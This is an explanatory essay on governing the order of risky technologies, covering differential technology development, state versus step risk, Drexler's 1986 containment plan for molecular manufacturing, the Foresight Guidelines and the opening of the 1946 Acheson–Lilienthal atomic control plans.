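# Staged development and containment as ways to govern the order of risky technologies

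## What it means to govern the order of technologies

Differential technology development is a policy approach that tries to influence the relative timing of technologies so that those that reduce a risk arrive before those that raise it. Ordinary regulation, by contrast, sets rules for the use of one product or activity at a time. Staged development governs order within a single technology. Its developers work in planned steps, and before each new step they review the results of the last one at a point called a stage gate. Differential technology development and staged development matter most where a technology can reach irreversible release, the point after which nobody can recall it because it copies itself or because the knowledge of how to make it has spread.

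The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it. A ban that some people break may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, since a little cheating does little damage. But if the ban is on tiny machines that copy themselves in the open environment, a single breach could end humanity. People can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed holding back the implementation of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

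Bostrom returned to the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The 2019 version replaces the word "implementation", used in 2002, with "development". This small change matters for staged schemes because a group that builds a dangerous device in a sealed laboratory and keeps it there has developed it without implementing it.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues brought the idea to a wider policy audience in a 2022 preprint, *Differential technology development*, which they published in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*. While Bostrom sorts technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones, they start from a specific risk and look across a portfolio of technologies for interactions that would reduce it. They name three kinds of technology worth advancing, which Sandberg, a co-author, explains in his book chapter *Differential Technology Development*.

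A safety technology modifies the dangerous one. In the 1960s the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the code from arming the weapon. The armed forces resented the locks and were slow to adopt them, and the codes may for a time have been strings of zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features added late often do little. A defensive technology leaves the dangerous one as it is and reduces the harm, as a vaccine does against a biological weapon. A substitute gives the same benefit at less risk. Solar power is the usual example, and the best evidence that people can push a protective technology forward on purpose. Its backers kept investing while it was still uncompetitive, and the price of a module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of total shipments. Sandberg thinks heavy spending on the Manhattan Project and the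 Apollo programme brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but he calls them bad models, because rivalry between great powers drove both and each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

### From whether to when

Much of the case for working on timing rests on Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. Sandberg supports it with examples of ideas that were realized long after they were conceived. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before the helicopter, and Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, most of which engineers had built by 1991. Sandberg concedes that there are countless possible machines nobody will ever build.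 The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flight, rather than every device that might provide them.

This support is suggestive at best, because a list of ideas that people eventually put into practice cannot show how many important ones nobody ever will. The conjecture is also conditional, and Sandberg himself considers the prospect of world-ending inventions a good reason for coordinated efforts to keep the conjecture from coming true.

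Suppose it is roughly right that every possible technology will eventually be developed. A ban on a dangerous technology can then only delay it, and the ban's value depends on what people do in the meantime. Bostrom's point to technological determinists is that it would still be better for protection to arrive before the danger it protects against, or failing that, soon after. Sandberg offers two alternative histories. If vaccines had been invented before the first long sea voyages, as they could have been, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the pandemics that followed European contact. If space rockets had come well before nuclear weapons, some people might have lived off the planet by the time nuclear war became possible. The second history is much more speculative than the first. Both depend on the order of inventions being partly accidental. Sandberg thinks this is common,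 because many technologies develop slowly and independently, and some are known but go unused for a long time until somebody invests in them.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he compares bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He points out that public opposition never ended nuclear power, but plausibly made certain kinds of reactor so costly to develop that nobody explored them. On this view, society partly decides a technology's commercial potential. Bans do work better against some technologies, chiefly those that need large, visible plants. A long enough delay is also hard to distinguish from a ban.

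### Better order, smaller steps, later arrival

Someone who wants to "slow down" a technology may have any of three aims in mind, and they call for different measures.

In a better order, a particular protection exists before the technology that makes it necessary. For example, screening software that blocks the printing of dangerous viruses should work before laboratories can buy benchtop machines that print DNA. Someone who cares only about order does not mind whether the machines arrive in 2030 or 2050, as long as the screening works by then. The natural measures are to fund the screening and delay sales of the machines until it works.

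When a technology improves in small steps, accidents tend to happen while they are still small, and people can work on protection with a fair idea of what the mature technology will look like. Stage gates help keep the steps small, but delay alone may not. If researchers stopped improving AI software for ten years while chips kept getting cheaper, the first systems built afterwards could bring a sudden leap in capability.

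Delaying a risky technology gives everything else more time to develop, including laws, habits and protective ideas that nobody has had yet. Because delay is the least targeted of the aims, it depends least on guessing correctly which protection will matter. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field) until 2040. Axios reported in *First look* (2026) that the group's researchers believe people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development so that the world is ready.

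The total risk from a dangerous technology depends partly on how long it exists before there is a defence against it. In a hypothetical example, the technology arrives in year 10 and the defence in year 30, with a 1% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The chance of getting through all twenty years is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the total risk is about 18%. With a gap of five years, it is about 5%. In general, a yearly risk *p* over a gap of *n* years gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

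| What changes (all figures invented) | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Yearly risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | year 10 | year 30 | 1% | 18% |
| Defence comes 15 years sooner | year 10 | year 15 | 1% | 5% |
| Danger comes 15 years later | year 25 | year 30 | 1% | 5% |
| Both come 10 years later | year 20 | year 40 | 1% | 18% |
| Smaller steps halve the yearly risk | year 10 | year 30 | 0.5% | 10% |

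Hastening the defence and delaying the danger have the same effect here. Delaying both by ten years leaves the total risk unchanged, unless people use the extra time to lower the yearly risk. The constant 1% yearly risk is a simplification. If the risk climbs as more people get hold of the technology, the last years of a long gap are the most dangerous, and closing the gap early reduces the total risk by more than the table shows.

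The formula also shows a limit of the approach. If no defence is ever developed, the total risk passes 63% within a century and keeps rising. Bostrom accepts that differential development does not by itself solve cases in which protection is much harder to develop than destruction, or in which destruction keeps the advantage even once technology has matured.

### State risk and step risk

The danger in the example builds up with time, but not all dangers do. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks, and *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, briefly defines both. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. For example, if asteroids cannot be deflected, a strike by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A step risk comes from a transition, and its size does not generally depend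 on how long the transition takes. The standard example is the creation of the first superintelligence. A state risk gives people a reason to leave the condition soon, while a step risk by itself gives no reason to hurry or to wait, and waiting helps only if something improves in the meantime.

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects to atomic precision and could be made to copy themselves. He reasoned that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that having nanotechnology first would do little to reduce them. A superintelligence, however, could speed the design of defences against destructive replicators and so shorten the time the world is without such defences. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would help if the better route to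 superintelligence goes through uploading, the transfer of human minds into computers, because it would make uploading easier.

Bostrom's argument depends partly on how much waiting would reduce the risk from superintelligence, as another set of invented figures shows. Suppose the arrival of nanotechnology carries a 5% risk and the arrival of superintelligence 10%, and that a superintelligence that turns out well would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity runs both risks, about 14.5% in total (1 − 0.95 × 0.90). If superintelligence comes first, humanity runs only the 10% risk. But if waiting gives researchers time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 4%, the total risk with nanotechnology first falls to about 9%, and Bostrom's preferred order, superintelligence first, becomes the more dangerous one. Nielsen disputes the premise that superintelligence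 would remove the danger from nanotechnology. He objects that if superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, it makes the nanotechnology problem worse.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance of catastrophe from a superintelligence built in 2022 at 50%, and guessed that each year of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue beneficial goals) would reduce it by about one percentage point. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it adds less than one point of risk from all other sources. Natural hazards add far less than that, since the philosopher Toby Ord estimates their risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 points a year. Other technologies that people may develop during the delay, such as engineered viruses, could add enough risk to outweigh the benefit of waiting. McAleese calls his two figures very uncertain, and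 the useful part of his work is the comparison between the risk a delay removes and the risk it adds.

Bostrom's view of when superintelligence should arrive seems to have changed. In 2002 he wanted it early. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, he had come to think that faster computer hardware was probably bad, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner, and he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. Wanting superintelligence to arrive late is consistent with wanting it before nanotechnology.

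The same notes record an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect some 10²² stars but no sign that any civilisation has spread among them, so something must almost always prevent such spread. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not runaway AI, which would itself spread visibly. Dangers that strike before AI, including unknown ones, would then deserve more weight, and waiting would be riskier than Bostrom allowed. The strength of this objection depends on contested reasoning about what observers in humanity's position should expect to see.

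### Ways of holding a technology in

Any planned sequence needs a way to keep the dangerous technology out of general use until protection against it is ready. The available methods control different things, so the technology can escape them at different points.

Physical containment uses walls, filters, procedures or network isolation to confine a dangerous object. It can fail through a worker's mistake or a broken seal, and even perfect containment doesn't stop a second group from building the same object elsewhere. Containment can also make a technology less useful. Sandberg observes that a fence works well enough around an industrial robot, but a self-driving car can't do its job if it is fenced in. For highly capable AI, he thinks it is far more feasible to control what the system is motivated to do than to keep an unruly system contained.

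Built-in containment is a design feature that stops a thing from surviving, copying itself or spreading outside its intended setting. In organisms, this is called biological containment. One proposal is to give engineered organisms a genetic code that other life cannot read, so that their genes are useless to any wild microbe that picks them up. Because the feature is part of the organism, it still works after physical barriers fail. However, mutation may undo it, and no one can make a careless or hostile builder include it. Sandberg adds that designers would have to ensure that the recoded organisms did not gain an advantage over natural ones.

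Secrecy tries to slow a technology by restricting the knowledge behind it. Bostrom describes the difficulty this posed for Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later urged colleagues not to publish on it. Szilard could persuade few of them without explaining his reasons, and explaining them spread the dangerous idea. Secrecy also doesn't prevent independent discovery. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb in 1949, but on the estimate Bostrom cites, it would have succeeded without them within another year or two. And censors have to recognise what needs hiding. In the 1960s Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

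Legal limits bind only people and organisations that can be found and have something to lose. Since 1996 the Dickey-Wicker amendment has barred US federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, but private funders carried on, and several states paid for the work themselves to keep it from moving abroad. A moratorium, an agreed halt until stated conditions are met, has the same weakness because it binds only those who agreed to it or can be compelled to comply.

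How many violations a restriction can tolerate depends on the technology. A law that most people obey may be enough for a toxic chemical, but it is not enough for something that copies itself, because a few violators can start a spread that everyone else's compliance doesn't prevent.

### Objections and replies

Critics of this approach doubt that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will raise risk. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, for example, told a questioner that it would make war impossible. The general problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, author of *The Social Control of Technology*. People can still change a technology's course while it is young, but they do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, industries and habits have grown up around it and change is expensive.

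Sandbrink and colleagues reply that people can sometimes anticipate a technology's effects and can sometimes alter its timing. Sandberg argues that foresight is easier when the risk follows from what defines the technology. Physicists could tell that a nuclear weapon would outclass any chemical explosive long before one existed, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Foresight is also easier when a technology develops incrementally, so that its misuse grows along a visible trend, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch the effects and respond, as they did with cars. These conditions are reasonable, but a general-purpose technology with many indirect effects meets few of them, as Sandberg acknowledges. Staged development is partly an attempt to escape the dilemma by learning a technology's effects while stopping is still easy.

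A second objection is that most technologies can be used for both harm and protection. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is never possible "to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Clancy, 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). He expected secrecy to last perhaps five years and any division into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten. Clancy, an economist, replies that a few years may be enough if AI is about to transform society anyway. In the invented example, shortening the twenty-year gap by five years lowers the total risk from 18% to 14%, a real but limited gain.

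Sandberg hopes to get around the problem by relying on agreement about protection, because he thinks people dispute what makes things safer less often than whether a technology is good or bad. In Nielsen's experience, however, even well-informed people disagree about what makes things safer. Some have told him that brain-computer interfaces are "obviously" defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI, and others that they are "obviously" offensive, because companies or governments could use them to control minds. A missile shield protects a country but may also tempt it to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who has it when the target population does not. Bostrom's 2002 list of ways to reduce risk has also dated. It recommends surveillance and early superintelligence, but Nielsen suspects that few people today would include work on superintelligence.

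Nielsen has the stronger argument about powerful general technologies, but his examples count less against narrow measures such as a coded lock on a warhead. He keeps the idea himself, but asks that independent people from different backgrounds judge a line of work and review it at regular intervals. He also notes that supporters assume, usually without discussing it, that the cure for technology is more technology, which moves power towards those who build it. Sandbrink and colleagues leave some room for such worries by calling their approach one way to generate options, which people should then weigh more broadly.

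Delaying a technology may be hard unless a single actor or a few coordinated ones lead its development, according to a passage of the preprint quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*. But one willing funder may be enough to advance a vaccine or a screening tool, even if all the others misjudge its value. This is why Sandberg puts most of his effort into the positive half of the programme.

The hardest objection to any fixed order is that the defence may depend on the dangerous technology. If engineers need to have the technology for twenty years before they can build a defence, delaying the technology by fifteen years also delays the defence by fifteen, and the gap remains twenty years. Some economists go further and argue for speed. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner that Clancy describes, a richer society spends more on safety, so faster growth can raise the annual risk but lower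 the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. In the invented example, eight years at an annual risk of 2% give a total risk of about 15%, which is less than the total for twenty years at 1%.

Some defences depend less than they seem to on the harmful technology being built first. Large quantum computers will be able to break nearly all the encryption now in use, but cryptographers are already designing and deploying replacements because they knew from theory what such a machine could do. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) holds that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, which suits cases where the defence has to come second. AI is harder to place. Companies often argue that they must build stronger systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen agrees with them about the narrow technical problem, but adds that the same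 work is likely to lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

If a defence needs the dangerous technology, the remaining option is to keep the technology inside a container while people use it to build the defence. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed this for nanotechnology in 1986.

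## Drexler's 1986 plan for molecular manufacturing

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is a book for general readers about machines that build things molecule by molecule. Its central device is the assembler, a programmable machine smaller than a bacterium, with an arm that positions a small molecule against a larger object so that the two bond. By repeating this, assemblers could produce almost any stable arrangement of atoms. Living cells already contain a more limited machine of this kind, the ribosome, which builds proteins from instructions copied from DNA. Drexler expected engineers to learn to design new proteins, use them as tools to make tougher machines, and build assemblers within ten to fifty years.

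A machine that can build almost anything can also build a copy of itself. Drexler calls a self-copying machine a replicator. His example has a billion atoms, several times what he thinks it needs, and he assumes it places a million atoms a second, so one copy takes a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. The original alone would make 36 copies in ten hours, but because the copies also build copies, their number doubles every thousand seconds and passes 68 billion (2³⁶) in that time. Within a day they would weigh a ton, and within two days more than the Earth, if they had not run out of raw material long before. A replicator that needs special chemicals stops copying itself when they run out. Drexler feared one that could feed on living things and spread like pollen, an outcome that became known as "grey goo".

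### A period without a defence

In chapter 11, Drexler argues that dangerous replicators will be much easier to design than protection against them, because a replicator only has to feed and copy itself, while a defence has to recognise and stop every replicator that a clever enemy might design. He compares the difference to that between a bacterium and an immune system. The defence would also have to consist of vast numbers of tiny machines, which only assemblers can make. Engineers could work on its design before assemblers exist, but Drexler doubts that even a vigorous effort would have it ready in time. He therefore expects a period when somebody could make a dangerous replicator and nobody could stop it. Since he cannot eliminate this period, he tries to lower the risk while it lasts.

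Drexler addresses his plan to what he calls the leading force, the group that develops assemblers first. He presumes that a government or an alliance will control this group because assemblers would matter so much in war, and asks readers to pretend for the moment that well-meaning people set its policy.

### Containing the first assemblers

The leading force begins by isolating its replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. Drexler thinks simple replicators will be fairly easy to isolate because they have no intelligence and won't be designed to escape.

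Drexler adds built-in containment in case the laboratory walls fail. A counter can stop a replicator after a fixed number of copies. Designers can also make the replicator depend on a synthetic "vitamin" or on strange conditions found only in the laboratory. A mutant might escape these limits, so each replicator would carry several copies of its instructions, repair any errors, and stop working long before it had collected enough damage for a lasting mutation. Drexler expects that a mutation would in any case break a replicator rather than improve it, just as random changes make most computer programs fail. Organisms cope better with mutations because they descend from ancestors that survived by evolving.

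These measures protect against accidents but do little against a thief or a rival government, which Drexler considers the greater problem. He proposes giving the public limited assemblers, which would provide most of what people want from assemblers in a form they cannot misuse. A limited assembler would make only the products in its program, and could copy itself only a set number of times or not at all. One system might grow a rocket engine in a vat in less than a day, while others make houses, computers or toothbrushes. Reprogramming them would take special tools that only an assembler could build. Drexler hopes that cheap goods would give people less reason to steal unrestricted assemblers or develop their own.

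Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers that they can program freely. Drexler proposes giving them a sealed assembler laboratory, a thumb-sized device that plugs into a computer. The user steers a simulated arm on the screen to build things out of coloured spheres that represent atoms. A computer in the base of the laboratory makes a real arm do the same with real atoms, and checks the results to correct its simulation. This work happens at the centre of a sphere built in layers.

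| Layer, from the outside in | What it does |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Set off the demolition charge if anyone tries to remove or pierce them |
| Thick shell of prestressed diamond composite | Holds in the pressure when the charge burns |
| Thermal insulation | Slows the escape of heat |
| Shell of metal and oxidiser, the size of a peppercorn | Serves as the demolition charge, which burns in a fraction of a second |
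| Smaller composite shell | Encloses the inner sensors |
| More sensors | Set off the charge if anything breaks out |
| Work space no wider than a human hair | Holds up to millions of assemblers |

The charge burns almost as hot as the surface of the Sun, hot enough to melt any possible material. Fine wires carry power and signals through the layers, so information can get out but no object can. Drexler thought people could safely build anything inside, including voracious replicators. Hobbyists would exchange programs for gadgets, and medical engineers would develop machines that repair cells.

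*Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, puts the sealed laboratory at a remote site instead of on the user's desk. A researcher in Texas might run experiments over a network in a laboratory in Maine, whose operators would be accountable to regulators for ensuring that only information left it. For a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick around a person.

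The plan's stage gate is a public safety review between invention and release. If a design passes, its makers program limited assemblers to produce it for everyone. Drexler does not say who would conduct the review or what a design would need to pass. He comes closest in a later chapter on "fact forums", an idea he took from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz. Each side in a technical dispute would list the facts it thinks most important, a referee would look for statements that both accept, and a panel of experts from neighbouring fields would give opinions on the rest. A forum could examine whether a particular replicator is safe, but it would have no power to approve or forbid it.

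The leading force would also hide how it made the first assemblers. It could divide the work so that hardly anyone knew more than a small part of it, and later destroy the records. Drexler thinks little would be lost, because the protein machines used to build the first crude assemblers would soon be obsolete. He expects secrecy to delay other groups but not stop them. Only universal policing on a totalitarian scale could prevent independent development indefinitely, and he considers such policing roughly as dangerous as the replicators.

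### Active shields

Drexler intends the delay to give the leading force time to build active shields, automated defences that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt germs. He prefers them to fixed walls, which a large, organised attack can breach. He proposes developing them through contests inside sealed laboratories of various sizes. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would invent replicators and shields and test them against one another until they had found the minimum a defence needs to win reliably. The best shields would then go through trials in Earthlike environments in space.

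Drexler also wants shields that nobody can use for attack, and he illustrates this with missile defence. A space-based system that fires only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launched them, cannot be used to enforce a blockade or start a war. This would partly address Nielsen's worry that a country with a missile shield will be tempted to strike first, as long as other countries can confirm how the system behaves. Drexler would let them inspect the key designs and production steps.

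Drexler cannot describe a working shield, so he argues mostly by analogy that one is possible. Cells defend themselves against viruses, bodies against bacteria, and societies against criminals. In each case the defender is on home ground, with stockpiles and prepared positions. He adds that the leading force has two advantages. It will probably be strong enough for a time to keep its opponents from catching up, so a shield would face only what attackers could gather in secret. It would also have automated engineering systems, and if these work a million times faster than people, a year of their work would equal a million years of human design.

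Drexler's analogy with immune systems is weaker than it looks. Immune systems often fail, as he acknowledges, and a species survives these failures because enough of its members live. A shield against something that can consume the whole biosphere cannot fail even once. The point about attackers working in secret is stronger, but it holds only if the leading force dominates everyone else.

Nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) looked at how much warning defenders would get in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He calculated that a replicator copying itself every 100 seconds could in theory convert all life on Earth in about two hours if only its copying speed limited it. Wind would take about a month to spread it around the globe from a single place. An attacker who released it at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut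 the spreading time to about six hours.

Heat is a more useful limit for the defenders, because working replicators give off a great deal of it. Freitas estimates that replicators working slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, which he puts near the threshold of immediate detection, would take about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would release heat more quickly and be detected sooner. He also thinks such a machine is very unlikely to arise by accident, because building one would require deliberately solving many difficult problems. His figures depend on assumptions about how much energy the machines use, and they concern only detection, so someone would still have to be watching and have a defence ready to deploy.

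### Designs that leave the laboratory

Drexler's plan assumes that any information can safely leave a sealed laboratory, because a replicator design does nothing without a machine that can build it, and nobody outside the leading force would have an unrestricted assembler except in such a laboratory. This is true only while the leading force keeps its monopoly, and Drexler expects another group to develop assemblers eventually. That group could then use any dangerous design that hobbyists had exchanged. It could also use the designs that had beaten prototype shields, which the contests would have produced deliberately and tested against the best defences of the day.

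The 1991 version does not close this gap. The remote laboratory must keep its customers' work confidential, so regulators would check that no object gets out, but not what the researchers had learned. Drexler argues that openness lets a whole society work on protection, which speeds up development of the shields. He may well be right, but the shields would then have to work before the first rival assembler does. Keeping the most dangerous designs secret would reduce this risk, but fewer people would look for flaws in the shields.

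### Why no single strategy is enough

In chapter 12 Drexler considers whether a simpler policy would do. He was writing during the Cold War, from the standpoint of the democracies. He argues that personal restraint, in which researchers decline to do dangerous work, fails because others will do it instead. Local suppression means campaigning for laws against the research in one country or alliance. Such campaigns can succeed only where the public has power, so success would hand the lead to a more repressive state. Drexler sees some sense in giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because nuclear weapons cannot occupy territory or govern people, and a population can still resist an invader. But he argues that a state with assemblers and advanced AI could rule or exterminate a population no matter how it resisted.

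Drexler finds a worldwide ban more promising but almost impossible to negotiate and enforce. Nuclear technology needs rare isotopes and fairly large plants, so a treaty can define it and inspectors can look for it, whereas ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or economic benefits and with no natural place to stop. Dangerous replicators are also microscopic. Inspectors could never rule out that some laboratory was close to a breakthrough.

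Suppressing the technology by force would mean conquering and occupying countries that have nuclear weapons. Even if that worked, the world would have to trust the conqueror to give up the technology too, and to keep watch everywhere forever. If the watch failed, the danger would emerge in secret, and nobody would have been allowed to work openly on shields against it.

Drexler is almost as wary of racing ahead alone. A secret military programme would need so many people for so many years that the Soviet leadership would find out, and it might attack while it still could. A balance of power would not hold either, because replicators could multiply so fast that falling one day behind could be fatal.

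Drexler treats cooperative development, in which the two blocs would share their tools and results, most sympathetically. He thinks it may be easier than arms control, because engineers on both sides already share a language of mathematics and diagrams, and the Americans and Soviets had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. Verifying a ban would also require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, which is about as intimate as working together. But sharing would give both sides weapons without giving either a shield. Drexler compares them to two equally matched gunmen with weapons drawn, where whoever shoots first survives. Sharing would also do nothing about accidents or other countries.

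Drexler's own strategy combines parts of these. Under it, the democracies keep a lead large enough to proceed with caution, delay selected dangers, and use the time to build active shields. They try to threaten hostile powers as little as possible by running the work through open and stable institutions, inviting Soviet participation, and not challenging any government's control of its own territory.

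### Whether anyone would have a comfortable lead

Parts of this strategy conflict. In chapter 11 the leading force probably uses its strength to keep opponents from catching up, while in chapter 12 it leaves every government in control of its own territory. A rival would develop assemblers in laboratories on its own territory, and Drexler does not explain how the leading force could stop it there while leaving it in control. The strategy's openness also conflicts with its secrecy, because an institution that destroys its records of the first assemblers will find it harder to persuade a nervous rival that it has nothing to hide.

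The strategy also needs a long lead. Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), doubts that any country would get one. He expects a race to begin once assemblers seem about five years away, led by the United States, Japan and Europe, with countries such as Russia, China and India also taking part. Costs rise more steeply the earlier a country wants to finish, so even an enormous effort might gain it only a few years. During those years it would have to decide whether to stop everyone else by force. Gubrud thinks a democracy would be reluctant to attack a large nuclear power that had not provoked it. If it held back, several states would reach molecular manufacturing at about the same time.

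In his account, what follows is worse than the nuclear arms race. If weapons factories can copy themselves every fifteen minutes, a country that starts an hour late is four doublings behind and has a sixteenth of its rival's capacity, until raw materials run short. Each side therefore has a strong reason to start building first. Once the two sides' weapons are mixed together at sea and in space, each side also has a reason to shoot first. Drexler and Gubrud agree that speed would make a balance of power unstable. Drexler concludes that the democracies must stay ahead, while Gubrud concludes that states need a shared security system before the race starts.

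Drexler and Gubrud also disagree about verification, partly because they worry about different threats. Drexler worries about a single hidden laboratory, which inspectors would probably miss. Gubrud is concerned with huge arsenals, and he thinks countries could reassure each other by allowing monitoring on their own territory. Both can be right, because Gubrud's inspectors might prevent an arms race and still miss a terrorist. Gubrud concedes that weak arrangements of this kind would collapse in a serious crisis if countries kept threatening one another.

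*Unbounding the Future*, by Drexler and his co-authors, describes a similar failure in a fictional scenario. Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps the method quiet, but the secrecy hardly slows anyone. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles, and the United States follows a year later. All the powers are formally or informally allied, but their military planners keep finding ways the leader could safely strike first. Defences seem possible in principle, but it seems they could not be built in time. Because the scenario is fiction, its weight as evidence depends entirely on its assumptions.

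### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and a sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a workshop in Monterey, California, to write rules for the field. Drexler took part. The Foresight Institute published the result for open review in 2000 as version 3.7 of the *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology*. That same year, an article in *Wired* by the computer scientist Bill Joy made self-replicating machines a public concern.

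The guidelines keep the built-in containment of 1986 and make it more specific. No artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. A replicator might depend on an artificial fuel, stop on a set date, or need a broadcast signal to copy itself. Its instructions should be encrypted so that a single copying error scrambles all of them, and it should leave a record that inspectors can trace. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a technical survey by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, credits Drexler's book with the first discussion of such safeguards for molecular machines.

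The guidelines omit most of the 1986 sequence, including the leading force that would decide when each step may begin. They recommend that developers regulate themselves, following the model of the US National Institutes of Health's rules for recombinant DNA, and suggest cheaper insurance for those who comply. Tools for developing molecular manufacturing should go only to responsible groups that accept the rules, while approved products can go to anyone, much as Drexler had wanted for limited assemblers. The group did not endorse a treaty and argued that even a 99.99% effective ban would not be enough, an argument similar to one Bostrom made two years later. The same reasoning counts against voluntary rules, which bind even fewer people.

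Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, rewrote the rules as scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He reports that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had made the guidelines hard to accept. He is also more cautious about shields than Drexler, who had hoped for permanent protection. Jacobstein warns that a skilled attacker might reprogram an artificial immune system to attack what it protects, as the immune system attacks the body in autoimmune disease. He would still build one, with several layers of security and constant improvement, but expects attackers to keep adapting.

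### Factories instead of free-living replicators

By 2006 the guidelines also reflected a change in Drexler's view. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not need small machines that copy themselves. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that he should have started sooner to describe a desktop factory with tiny parts, about as mobile as a printer. Such a factory would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of assemblers, so nobody would have a commercial reason to do the difficult work of making a runaway replicator. According to Jacobstein, a machine taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

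Sandbrink and colleagues would call a factory of this kind a substitute. It makes an accident much less likely, but the 1986 plan already handled accidents better than it handled the rest of the problem. Jacobstein warns that a sophisticated group could still build free-living replicators deliberately, though with considerable difficulty. The new design also does not remove the arms race. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, estimates that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. If those products can include another factory, capacity can still double several times a day. Drexler came to see the chief danger as what people would choose to do with the technology amid economic and strategic competition.

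Scientists have also disputed whether molecular manufacturing is possible. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that it was impossible, and Drexler recalls that the subject was taboo in the United States for about a decade. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's technical work and found that the speed and error rates of such systems "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". The committee called for experiments.

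Progress since then has been greatest on the first step of Drexler's route. In 1986, biochemists could not predict how a long protein would fold. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting the structures of natural ones. Drexler allowed fifty years, until 2036, for a general-purpose assembler and a desktop factory of the kind he describes, but no laboratory has publicly demonstrated either.

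## The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy

Drexler thought a treaty could control nuclear technology more easily than nanotechnology, because nuclear technology needs rare isotopes and fairly large plants. Forty years before he published his plan, five consultants to the US State Department had designed a system of control around those two facts. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and three company executives. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, supervised the consultants, and their report became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

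Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. It had about half a dozen in mid-1946 and two dozen two years later, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?*, a 1986 retrospective by Bertrand Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation in the talks on international control. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian governments had declared that there was no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly of it. The protection that had to come first was therefore rules and institutions rather than a device like Drexler's active shield.

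### Why inspectors would not be enough

Under the simplest plan, every country would promise not to build bombs, and inspectors would check that it kept the promise. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, began with this plan but unanimously rejected it. A bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium, or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that engineers must separate from the common form by enrichment. Both materials can also fuel power stations. A peaceful programme and a military one look the same for most of the steps between mining uranium and building a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners meant to do with its product.

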